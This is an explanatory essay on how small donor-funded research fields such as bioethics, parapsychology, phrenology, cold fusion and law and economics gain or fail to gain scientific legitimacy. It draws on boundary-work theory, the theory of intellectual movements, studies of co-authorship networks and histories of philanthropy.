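# How small donor-funded research fields gain or fail to gain scientific legitimacy

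## What makes a research field scientifically legitimate?

A small donor-funded research field is a line of inquiry started by a handful of organisations and one or a few private donors before universities or public agencies took much interest. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, started roughly this way in the late 1960s, and American medical schools now teach it routinely. Parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, also had rich backers and a university laboratory, yet most scientists still place it outside science. Research on the risk of human extinction and research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally are both too young for anyone to say whether they will be accepted. A field's acceptance depends partly on how its members publish, test and argue for their ideas and partly on whether they are right, and these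 two influences are hard to separate.

### Three kinds of standing

A research field is a body of researchers who share questions, methods and outlets and who judge one another's work. *Estimating the size of fields in biomedical sciences* describes fields as groups of scientists working on discrete problems within fuzzy borders, and as social units in which scientists find many of their friends and contacts. Mutual judgement is the part of a field that a donor cannot buy directly. A foundation can pay twenty people to write about a topic, but they become a field only when they start refereeing, citing and correcting each other.

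Scientific legitimacy is acceptance by researchers outside a field that its questions and methods belong to science, whether or not its claims prove true. A field's own members therefore cannot confer it. The idea comes from a broader one in the study of organisations, where legitimacy means roughly how far evaluators find something acceptable or appropriate by the norms of their society (Siraz et al., 2022, *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*). Siraz et al. also note that scholars have mostly treated legitimacy as all or nothing. That fits research fields badly, because outsiders may take a field's question seriously but think its methods are poor.

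Marginalisation is a field's lasting exclusion from mainstream journals, posts, grants and societies. The exclusion has to be lasting because every new field starts out excluded.

Scientific legitimacy is distinct from institutional footing (posts, degrees, journals, public grants) and from public or political standing (press coverage, book sales, influence on laws), though people often confuse them because each tends to bring the others. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) describes legitimacy as a way for organisations to gain support and secure the resources they need to grow. But a donor can endow a professorship in a subject that the professor's colleagues think is nonsense. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a survey for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reports that early bioethicists shaped laws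 and court decisions while many doctors resented them. He also reports that advocates of molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, drew wide press coverage but had little success with chemists.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers and sociologists long looked for some feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be one that evidence could refute, and Robert Merton pointed to social norms such as organised scepticism. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead examined how people separate science from non-science in practice, as when school administrators include chemistry in the timetable but not alchemy, or grant agencies fund physicists but not psychics. He used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' own efforts to draw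 this line, which they do by emphasising features of science that a rival seems to lack.

Phrenology shows how this goes. Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist and physician, argued in the late eighteenth century that the brain consists of separate organs, each serving one mental faculty, and that an organ's size shows the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists claimed on this basis to read character from the bumps on a skull. Their leading advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a real scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies attacked him on three fronts:

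- Combe said phrenology could settle religious and political questions. The anatomists replied that these ambitions had spoiled his objectivity.
- Combe held that the cerebellum governed the sex drive and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that apparently showed the opposite. Combe did not give way, and said that phrenology was an "estimative" science and not an exact one.
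- Combe told his audiences to look at heads and judge for themselves. Hamilton answered that an untrained public could not follow the finer points.

The phrenologist George Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and he never got a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He did rather well outside science, and successfully lobbied for prison programmes that would train inmates for work suited to their supposed innate capacities. Phrenology therefore had public and even political standing, but no institutional footing or scientific acceptance. Physiological psychologists meanwhile adopted some of Gall's ideas but still excluded Combe.

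Gieryn explains the exclusion largely by the anatomists' interest in protecting their reputation, their share of university teaching, and an uneasy peace with the Church. They may still have been sincere, since science is both empirical and theoretical, both useful and pure, and scientists stress whichever side serves them. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and factual when arguing against clergymen, and as theoretical and disinterested when arguing against engineers. Gieryn expects such arguments when a profession wants to expand into others' territory, keep rivals out, or protect its independence from outside control. New fields mostly face attempts to keep rivals out, which use labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur". Laypeople also draw boundaries around science. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, has a chapter on how the US Congress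 separated natural from social science.

The theory leaves open whether the anatomists were right. They had professional reasons to want Combe gone, but Hamilton also had measurements. A motive for rejecting a claim is not evidence that the claim is true, and skull bumps do not reveal character. Boundary-work is therefore worth looking for in every dispute over a new field, but finding it does not show that the field deserved better treatment.

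### Why private donors go first

Public agencies mostly award research money through peer review, in which established experts score proposals. This is awkward for a field that has no established experts. There is also some evidence that peer review disadvantages risky work in general. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They measured risk in four ways: whether a project produced extreme hits or flops, whether it disrupted earlier work, how far the scientist had moved from previous topics, and how far the project was from what peers were doing. On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points. According to a revised summary, the gap was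 wider for new investigators.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty in itself was associated with higher renewal rates, while risk was associated with lower ones. This is evidence against the idea that agencies dislike anything new. Every project in the data had already won a grant, so the study cannot show directly how reviewers treat a proposal from a field they have never heard of. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty for risk is larger than the one they could measure, because the riskiest applicants may never have won a first grant.

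Part of the explanation may be that agencies typically average their reviewers' scores, as *Choose Your Moments* points out, and a novel idea is less likely to get consistently high marks. A proposal that two reviewers love and one thinks absurd can lose to one that all three find decent. Officials who spend tax money also answer to politicians, and may want a steady record of successes to show them.

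A private donor can fund a project without convincing anyone else. In the 1980s, the NIH turned down Leroy Hood, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology who wanted to build an automatic DNA sequencer. The retail entrepreneur Sol Price then paid Hood $200,000 a year for several years, and the machine was ready by 1986. *Science Philanthropy Stories* (Conn and Laney, 2025) presents this as an example of what donors can do. Because the collection is meant to encourage new donors, it has no chapter on machines that failed.

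In Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), Cynthia Friend, president of the Kavli Foundation, a private science funder, says donors "de-risk" ideas because researchers need a proof of principle before federal agencies will consider them. Mark Raizen, a physicist who relies mostly on philanthropic grants, told Physics Today that foundations then tend to stop funding an idea because, once proven, it is no longer risky. A seed donor is a person or foundation that funds a field before public agencies or universities do. A young field with seed donors therefore has limited time to find other funders, who will mostly want other scientists' approval.

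Governments sometimes take up work that private funders began. In 2011 three private funders called a meeting on nanoscience and neuroscience that, according to *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* in Issues in Science and Technology, became the catalyst for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that drew in the US government.

The typical science donor pays for medicine at a familiar university nearby. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) examined US tax filings for 2010 to 2019 and found that about 35% of grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They also found that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year. This is consistent with Raizen, because a foundation can support the same university for decades and still drop each project as soon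 as it succeeds. In *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, Fiona Murray found a strong emphasis on translational medicine, research meant to turn laboratory results into treatments, and warned that donors may ignore other important fields. Donors who pay for telepathy experiments or extinction research are outliers, so a field that relies on them depends on very few people.

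The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* estimates that philanthropy paid for $27.0 billion of basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2024. That was 21% of the total, and the federal government paid half. For 2023, Physics Today also put philanthropy's share at 21%, but only about 15% was direct giving by foundations and other nonprofits. The rest came from earlier gifts, such as those in university endowments. Starting a field can cost far less. Muehlhauser guesses that $10 million to $20 million, spread over a decade or so, did much to establish bioethics.

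### Hindsight and truth

Two problems of method hang over any attempt to learn from these histories.

The choice of cases introduces hindsight bias. No one has a list of every field that donors have tried to start, so no one can draw a fair sample. Muehlhauser says he chose cases for the survey that had good sources and resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy was funding. Historians rarely write about a field that ended after two workshops, so the survey covers a mixture of successes and memorable failures. Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres) often work. This is probably true, but donors cannot learn from these cases how often they work.

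Knowing whether a field succeeded also affects how people judge its earlier choices, such as popular outreach. Muehlhauser suggests that going to the general public before doing much technical work may have hurt cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The same survey describes how the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass readership through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, early in the rise of one of the century's most successful intellectual movements. Hayek's ideas happened to suit big business, which may have mattered more than anything the movement did. Either case alone would be a poor guide to whether popular outreach helps a field.

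A worse problem is that a field may fail simply because its claims are false. Muehlhauser lists several habits that may have stunted cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, such as disparaging neighbouring scientists, but concedes that doubts about whether either can be done at all might entirely explain their slow growth. Bad conduct can also be a symptom of weak claims, because researchers with no results have more reason to turn to the press and complain about closed minds. But exclusion can itself lead to a lack of results, since it deprives a field of money and skilled people, whether or not its central idea is sound. Combe liked to compare himself to Galileo, whom the experts of the day had also rejected, but anyone whose claims are rejected can make that comparison, so it is worthless without some independent check on the claims.

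The timing of a field's rejection can help show why outsiders rejected it. If they shut it out before anyone had tested its claims, the field's conduct or outsiders' prejudice probably played a part, whereas rejection after a run of failed tests points to the claims. It also helps to compare how the same idea fared with different proponents. Mainstream science accepted Gall's general notion that different parts of the brain do different jobs but not the phrenologists, which suggests that outsiders were judging more than the idea itself. For some fields, neither kind of evidence is much use. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, and much of bioethics consists of moral argument that no experiment could confirm. Acceptance of such fields has to rest on the quality of their reasoning and on how they treat their critics.

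The nine fields below differ widely in their present standing. Climate modelling is included for contrast, because governments paid for most of it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably grave permanent collapse. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI welfare researchers ask whether such systems can have experiences or interests that matter morally. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, has paid for much of the work in these last three fields. The dates are rough and mark the start of organised work, and each entry on present standing simplifies a good deal of dispute.

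| Field | Rough start | Main payers | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parapsychology | 1880s; university laboratory work from about 1930 | Private donors and bequests | Marginal, with its own journals and few posts |
| Climate modelling | 1950s | Governments | Fully accepted science |
| Cryonics | 1960s | Members and private donors | Outside mainstream biology and medicine |
| Bioethics | Late 1960s | Foundations and the US National Endowment for the Humanities | Established, with centres, journals and compulsory courses |
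| Molecular nanotechnology | Mid-1980s | Private donors | On the sidelines; "nanotechnology" now mostly means chemistry and materials science |
| Consciousness research | About 1990 | Universities and public grants, with a private foundation behind recent tests of rival theories | Accepted as a field, though scientists dispute whether one leading theory is science |
| Existential risk studies | Early 2000s | Technology donors and effective altruist funders | A small university foothold; methods in dispute |
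| AI safety research | About 2000 | A few donors at first, later AI companies and governments | Mainstream within AI research |
| AI welfare research | Early 2020s | Effective altruist funders and, on a small scale, AI companies | Very young, with few posts and much disagreement |

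## How does a scattered group of researchers become a field?

Scientific fields typically start with a few people at different institutions working on related problems, often under different names. Most of them have never written anything together. Sociologists have tried to explain how such people come to act as a group, and network researchers have measured how their collaborations become connected.

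### Movements against resistance

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) compare new research programmes with social movements. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Resistance is part of the definition because people who extend an accepted method in an accepted way have nobody to win over. These movements are temporary, and successful ones become ordinary science. Frickel and Gross draw on case studies of successes and failures to offer four propositions about when a movement is likely to start and succeed.

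A movement is more likely to start when high-status scholars object to the dominant ideas of their discipline. Breaking with one's colleagues is risky, but less so for a well-known professor than for a doctoral student. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, for example, founded ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations, in opposition to the grand theories of Talcott Parsons. Newcomers may object too. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory, mentions the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing ideas did not fit their experience.

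Once a movement exists, it does better when its members can get resources. Money and places to publish come first, but jobs, prestige and organisation also matter. Members eventually need secure academic posts. Junior members are important too, because they do much of the routine research, run conferences and edit journals.

Movements also need places where advocates can spend enough time with possible recruits to win them over, such as laboratories, departments, conferences and research retreats. Frickel and Gross call these places "micromobilization contexts". A department with a doctoral programme is especially useful because new students arrive every year.

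The last proposition concerns framing, which means describing a movement's ideas in a way that addresses the concerns of people already in the discipline. Advocates do this by appealing to how scholars see themselves, telling a story about the movement's founders, and distinguishing themselves from rivals. The phrenologist George Combe was badly placed by these standards, because he had no university post from which to recruit students and aimed his message at the public instead of anatomists.

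Phrenology was also false, but Frickel and Gross deliberately leave an idea's merit out of their conditions, because they work in a tradition of sociology that explains the acceptance of true and false ideas by the same kinds of social cause. Frickel put it a little more mildly in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. He called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken", and new ideas "necessary but insufficient", since the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. The theory may therefore help to explain why one of two equally sound programmes spread faster, but it can't be used to determine whether phrenology would have survived with better-placed advocates.

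*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that the four propositions list favourable conditions but give little detail on how any of them produces the result in a particular case. Resonance is also hard to observe in advance. If the only sign that a frame resonated is that the movement won, the proposition about framing can never be shown to be wrong. Frickel himself conceded to Muehlhauser that case studies do not produce general knowledge, and said he wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and decades.

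A much larger study gives the theory some indirect support. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, used software to identify nearly 60,000 new ideas, expressed as new terms, in papers from 1993 to 2016, and tracked them through 38 million publications. Ideas spread further when they reached large networks of authors with no ties to one another, when people used them consistently, and when they fitted established research traditions. The finding about fit resembles the proposition about framing, but fit may also be a sign that an idea is right, since true ideas should agree with one another. An idea can also spread without a field forming around it.

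### Asking for admission

Hambrick and Chen (2008), in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, describe the founders of new fields as closer to applicants than to the rebels Frickel and Gross describe. Their main case is strategic management, the study of how firms set their overall direction, which grew up among the other subjects taught in business schools. In their model, a field's founders have to differentiate it from its neighbours, mobilise people and resources, and build legitimacy with the established scholars whose approval they need.

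Differentiation and legitimacy can conflict. The more a group insists that neighbouring fields cannot handle its problems, the less willing researchers in those fields may be to accept it. But a group that copies those fields too closely has no reason to exist separately.

The evidence for the model is narrow. Hambrick and Chen studied one success, strategic management, in depth, and offered as a failure the Social Issues in Management division of the Academy of Management, a society of management scholars. *The Distinction of Fields* (2019), an essay on what counts as a field, reviews the model and reports errors in it. Strategic management also had an easier task in one respect, because nobody doubted that firms have strategies. People who study telepathy have to persuade outsiders that their subject exists, and even skilful campaigning may not be enough.

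### When the links join up

*The Distinction of Fields* also criticizes the lack of a definition precise enough to decide whether an area is a scientific field. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, propose a measurable criterion based on co-authorship networks, in which researchers are points and joint papers are the links between them. Early on, a field's network consists of many small, separate clusters. Past a certain size, the clusters merge until a chain of joint papers connects nearly any two authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that this merger marks the arrival of a full-fledged field, because people can collaborate widely only once they share questions, concepts and methods.

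They found that the number of links in a field follows a simple formula:

E = E_i N^α

Here N is the number of authors so far, E is the total number of links between them, and E_i and α are constants that differ from field to field. Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per author is 2E/N, which works out as:

2 E_i N^(α−1)

If α is greater than 1, this average rises as the field grows, so the network gets denser. If α is 1, the average stays at 2E_i however many people join.

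In research on cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like flaws in space left over from the early universe, E_i is 0.28 and α is 1.21, and the clusters merged at about 228 authors. At that size the formula gives 2 × 0.28 × 228^0.21, or about 1.75 links per author. For the 2,292 authors the field had by 2005, it gives about 2.8. The number of links therefore grew about sixteenfold while the number of authors grew tenfold. If α had been 1 from the merger on, the links would also have grown tenfold, and the average would have stayed at 1.75. The formula tends to underestimate links in small networks, and Bettencourt and Kaiser measured an average of 2.16 at 228 authors.

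The table gives their figures for all nine fields. The critical size is the number of authors at which the clusters merged. Nanotechnology here means the large mainstream field, not the small movement for molecular nanotechnology.

| Field | Years covered | Authors by the end | α | Critical size | Measured links per author at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapie and prions (infectious proteins that damage the brain) | 1960–2005 | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 | 2.03 |
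| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 | 2.85 |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 | 2.00 |
| Sustainability science | 1974–2009 | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.05 |
| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 | 2.16 |
| Cosmological inflation (rapid expansion of the early universe) | 1981–2005 | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 | 1.65 |
| H5N1 influenza (a bird flu) | 1988–2011 | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 | 3.67 |
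| Nanotechnology | 1990–2010 | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.72 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2011 | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 | 4.01 |

Across the nine fields, the critical size at which scattered groups merged ranged from 18 authors to 6,285, so no particular number of researchers makes a field. No particular number of links per author does either. According to Bettencourt and Kaiser, the nine fields merged in a similar way. One set of mathematical exponents, of the kind physicists use to describe boiling liquids, fitted all nine reasonably well, although the data near the transition were mostly limited and noisy. The fit implies that a field at the transition is a chain of tight groups, with a few people linking each group to the next.

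### Cold fusion

In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, or cold fusion, in a tabletop apparatus. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. In *Failed information epidemics*, Ackermann (2006) uses cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water, as examples of literatures in which an exciting report draws in many scientists, papers multiply, and the output dies away once nobody can confirm the finding.

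*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur), an earlier study of eight fields, included cold fusion as a classic case of "pathological" science. Cold fusion was the only field with an α consistent with 1, and its clusters never merged. Lack of people does not explain this. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), the report behind that study, counted 871 publications and 1,637 authors on cold fusion, and the clusters in eight of the nine fields in the table had merged with fewer authors.

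Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that pathological fields seemingly never go through the transition, but their sample contained only one such field, cold fusion, so this is a guess. Cold fusion researchers may have failed to build the ties that would have let them develop a shared method. But the map would look the same if most laboratories tried the experiment, published what they found and went back to other work. In that case, the missing links would be a result of the claim's failure. The second explanation seems likelier, given how many people tried the experiment and how few could repeat the result.

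### A larger test

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested whether the merger happens in fields that nobody has picked by hand. They took 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, posted to an online preprint archive between 1992 and 2015. Software sorted the papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without information about who wrote them. Citron and Way then drew a co-authorship network for each topic, month by month.

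In 22 topics the separate groups joined into a loose, branching tree and then into a dense mesh, much as in the earlier studies. In another 17 the network reached only the tree stage. In the remaining 11 no giant cluster formed. (The paper's text gives nine, but its full list has 11, which brings the total to 50.) Random sets of papers from the same archive developed quite differently, so the pattern does not come merely from pooling thousands of papers.

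They repeated the analysis on 660,000 papers from Web of Science, which covers experimental work better, and found a dense cluster in ten more topics. In total, 32 of the 50 topics had a dense cluster in at least one of the two collections.

Graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon that was the subject of the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, is an exception. It reached only the tree stage in both collections, though the software assigned just 400 or so papers to it in each. Citron and Way warn that a field without a dense cluster may still be well established, since research groups in some fields rarely work together. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of social network science, describes similar cases outside physics. In economic sociology, social network analysis and web science, the number of links grew faster than the number of authors (α above 1), yet no giant cluster appeared.

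The result also depends on several choices by the analyst:

- **When the records begin.** *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* traces the dramatic early growth of a giant cluster in its own data to the lack of papers from before 1991. People who had worked together for years looked like strangers until their next joint paper. This is less of a worry for a field with a clear starting date, such as carbon nanotubes, than for sustainability science.
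- **How long a link lasts.** The earlier studies kept every link for ever. When Citron and Way let links lapse after two or five years without a new joint paper, the giant cluster in some topics formed much more slowly or not at all. Quantum computing held together well under the five-year rule.
- **Where the field ends.** Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 25,464 authors on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, but their later paper has only 4,190 up to 2011. A running total cannot shrink, so either they searched differently the second time or one of the figures is a mistake.

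### Symptom or cause?

Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010), in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, traced in detail the growth of research on complex networks, which took off in the late 1990s and had produced 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors by the end of 2008. Only 2.8% of new links connected clusters that had been separate, because most people wrote with their existing co-authors, with co-authors of their co-authors or with newcomers. In late 2003 a single paper by four authors joined two large clusters. A few months later, two papers by members of a multinational European project connected distant branches of the tree-like network and closed its first large loop.

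The giant cluster formed around the time of the first international conference on the subject, in 2001. The conference may have helped, as Lee and colleagues think, but people in a field that is about to join up anyway are also likely to organise one.

They also deleted every link that its authors had not renewed within two years. In the field of complex networks, a connected core of about a tenth of all authors survived, although its members kept changing. In two topics whose heyday was the 1990s, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, the core shrank to under 1%. Yet physicists were still publishing on both at a steady rate and new authors were still arriving, so a count of papers would not have shown the decline.

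Co-authorship is a useful sign of a field's health. In most of the databases that *Who is the best connected scientist?* examines, 80% to 90% of authors belong to one cluster linked by joint papers. In 2008, Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested that policies to increase contact between scientists may speed up discovery. This is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it by increasing contact within one group of researchers and comparing the results with a group left alone. Good methods attract collaborators, who then improve the methods, so maps of joint papers cannot show which came first.

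A dense network can also be closed. If thirty people have all written papers with one another, each has 29 links, about ten times the average for cosmic strings, and they all belong to one cluster. A single paper with thirty authors would produce this pattern, and Lee and colleagues excluded papers with more than twenty authors.

The maps also cover only the people who publish in the field, while scientific legitimacy depends on researchers outside it. A small circle whose members referee, cite and write with one another would look like a fully formed field on such a map even if all other scientists thought its work worthless. Joint papers with sceptics or researchers in neighbouring disciplines would be better evidence of acceptance. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that single ideas became core concepts of science when they reached large networks of unrelated authors.

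## What can donors' money do for a new field?

A donor can pay for most of what brings researchers together, such as meetings, salaries, journals and training. Grant-makers call deliberate spending of this kind "field-building". Bioethics and law and economics (the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules) both received this kind of funding before they succeeded.

Muehlhauser's survey of early field growth covers bioethics and the conservative legal movement, in which he includes law and economics. He looked for cases in collections of philanthropic success stories, asked colleagues for suggestions, and read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly, but set aside fewer than ten hours for the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. The survey is therefore a better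 guide to what donors paid for than to what their money caused.

### How bioethics grew

In the 1960s, heart transplants, ventilators and dialysis machines raised questions that American doctors had seldom faced. Hospitals had too few dialysis machines, for example, so someone had to choose which patients to treat. Scientists, theologians and philosophers discussed such problems at a series of conferences. At a conference, people learn that others share their questions, but afterwards they return to their usual jobs. The theologian James Gustafson made this point at the time and called for centres with the staff and money for long-term work.

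The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded The Hastings Center, a bioethics research centre, in 1969. In an essay for its fiftieth anniversary, Callahan recalled that it began in his house and that neither founder had ever run an organisation or raised money. The early funders were John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities. Callahan and Gaylin expected to have at most five staff and a budget below $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s they had 15 staff and a yearly budget of nearly $1 million.

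A centre employs people to work on a field full-time, and it can bring in others for shorter periods. The Hastings Center's summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics, and its visiting scholars had time to write. Several of its early staff later ran bioethics centres elsewhere. A philosopher who spent 1984 there wrote in a comment on Callahan's essay that affiliation with the centre was enough to make a philosopher employable in a medical school.

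The centre also published a journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon led the field. Having a journal lets a new field publish work that older journals may not accept, and lets its members referee one another. But a journal also needs readers. According to Schütz's *Strategic Ambiguity* (2023), Callahan's centre started a second journal, *Hastings Center Studies*, for longer and more reflective work, and closed it in 1974 after two volumes. Callahan later said it had been harder to get money for broad questions about medicine and society than for clinical ones.

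The Kennedy Foundation chose a university, giving $1.35 million for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971. Rockefeller had advised Callahan and Gaylin that joining a university would be foolish, and the two feared losing their mix of disciplines. The Kennedy Institute set up professorships and a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophy department. These supply the secure posts and yearly recruits that a new field needs, according to Frickel and Gross's theory. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. According to *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia entry, dozens of centres followed over the next thirty years, almost all in universities.

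The institutes' staff were then available when the government wanted advice. In 1974, after scandals over medical experiments, Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects. Two years later the commission recruited Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, who wrote most of the *Belmont Report*, a short statement of principles for such research. Beauchamp and his colleague James Childress were already writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which rests on four principles: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

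Medical schools soon needed such a book. Of 102 American medical schools surveyed in 1972, 94 replied, and none of those required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Hospital ethics committees may have spread even faster. About 4% of larger hospitals had one according to a 1983 survey, compared with 60% of hospitals in 1985, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of hospital. In between, a presidential commission published a model law for setting up these committees.

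### Vacant ground or donors' money?

The philosopher Robert Baker, in *Before Bioethics* (2013), attributes this rise mainly to doctors' failures. In 1903 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors, turned its code of ethics into loose advice that each doctor could interpret alone, and it kept to that approach into the 1970s. Judges, officials and the public who wanted answers about transplants or experiments went to outsiders because the profession had no authoritative view to offer.

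Baker supports this with a comparison to Europe, which had the same new machines and similar moral problems, but whose medical societies had kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. Bioethicists had much less influence in both countries.

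The historian Mohr, in his review of the book, *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, finds the account largely persuasive. He draws out another reason for the field's success: its answers were useful to doctors. The concept of brain death, for example, let them switch off ventilators without a dispute. But Mohr objects that Baker never makes clear who belonged to the "American medical profession" at any given time, and shows little of how formal codes affected what ordinary doctors did. If most doctors ignored the codes, the change in 1903 mattered less than Baker thinks.

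Surgeons had neglected the ethics of new medical technology but still regarded the subject as theirs. At Senate hearings in 1968, prominent surgeons opposed even a commission to study it. Owen Wangensteen, who had trained many of them, told the senators that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Bioethicists overcame this opposition because Congress, the courts and, later, hospital regulators wanted opinions from people other than doctors.

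The rival explanation gives more weight to money. In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's survey, the sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of medicine Judith Swazey say it is "highly likely" that bioethics would have failed at the start without the foundations and federal agencies that paid for its first centres and study groups. They know the field's history well, but they also say that nobody has collected the data needed to compare its funding sources over time. Their claim also covers government money, as the National Institutes of Health paid for some of the first studies and the National Endowment for the Humanities was a major early supporter.

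Baker's comparison with Europe is inconclusive, because the foundations that paid for bioethics were American too. Europe probably differed from the United States in funding as well as in how its doctors behaved.

The two explanations are compatible. Baker's explanation accounts for the demand, and the grants help to explain why a group of full-time specialists was ready to meet it. Without the grants, the 1974 commission would still have needed advice, and would probably have found it among lawyers, theologians and a few philosophers. The field might have formed later and around different ideas. Muehlhauser similarly thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but adds that this is hard to know.

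Most of the large foundations stopped regularly funding bioethics after the 1980s. From 1995 to 1998, only about 5% of the 1,000 largest American foundations made any grant in bioethics. The field survived because medical schools had to teach ethics and hospitals had to run committees, so they employed bioethicists from their ordinary budgets.

### Law and economics

Law and economics had academic roots before it had much money. Marciano and Ramello (2014) trace it to before the Second World War and say it took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly under the influence of economists and legal scholars. Donors were involved fairly early. The Volker Fund, a conservative foundation, helped bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to the University of Chicago. The field nevertheless remained a speciality of Chicago and Yale.

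Its ideas were ordinary economics applied to new material. In accident law, for example, a court has to decide whether someone was careless. The economic answer compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, times the loss it would cause, L. Failing to take the precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Suppose a $100 railing would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so an owner who does not put up the railing is careless. Many areas of law had never been analyzed this way. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for work on bankruptcy that started from the point that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

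Henry Manne, a law professor, took law and economics beyond its two home universities. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and economists to set up a joint committee (Gindis and Medema, *One Man a Committee Does Not Make*, 2025), but little came of it. He had more success with a summer school he started at the University of Rochester in 1971, which taught economics to law professors. He added a permanent centre at the University of Miami in 1974, according to ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (2025).

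Donors can build a field cheaply by retraining people who already have posts. A new chair adds one person, and the law school has to agree to it. A law professor who spends a few weeks learning economics returns to an existing chair, teaches the subject for decades, and votes on whom the school hires next.

Manne also raised money for fellowships that let economists take a law degree. Sixteen of the 33 Olin Fellows, named after the John M. Olin Foundation, went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. The fellowships may not explain this, because economists who choose to spend three more years at university are likely to want academic careers anyway, and Muehlhauser has no figures for similar people without the fellowship.

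The Olin Foundation, which had learned of law and economics from Manne, began paying for programmes at the most prestigious law schools in the early 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they should have them too, and eight more set up Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989. A programme at a minor law school would have cost less, but it would not have made schools such as Columbia worry about falling behind.

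Money does not explain why law schools were receptive to law and economics. Gindis and Medema (2026), in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, credit Manne with driving the field's spread. But they argue that his success also depended on law schools already wanting more social science, and on the failure of a rival movement, law and society, to establish itself there. Law and society scholars, who applied sociology to law, also had donors. The Russell Sage Foundation paid for several of their university programmes in the 1960s. Both groups had money, good universities and the same interested law schools. Economists may have done better because they could give a judge or a professor a simple method that yielded an answer in almost any case.

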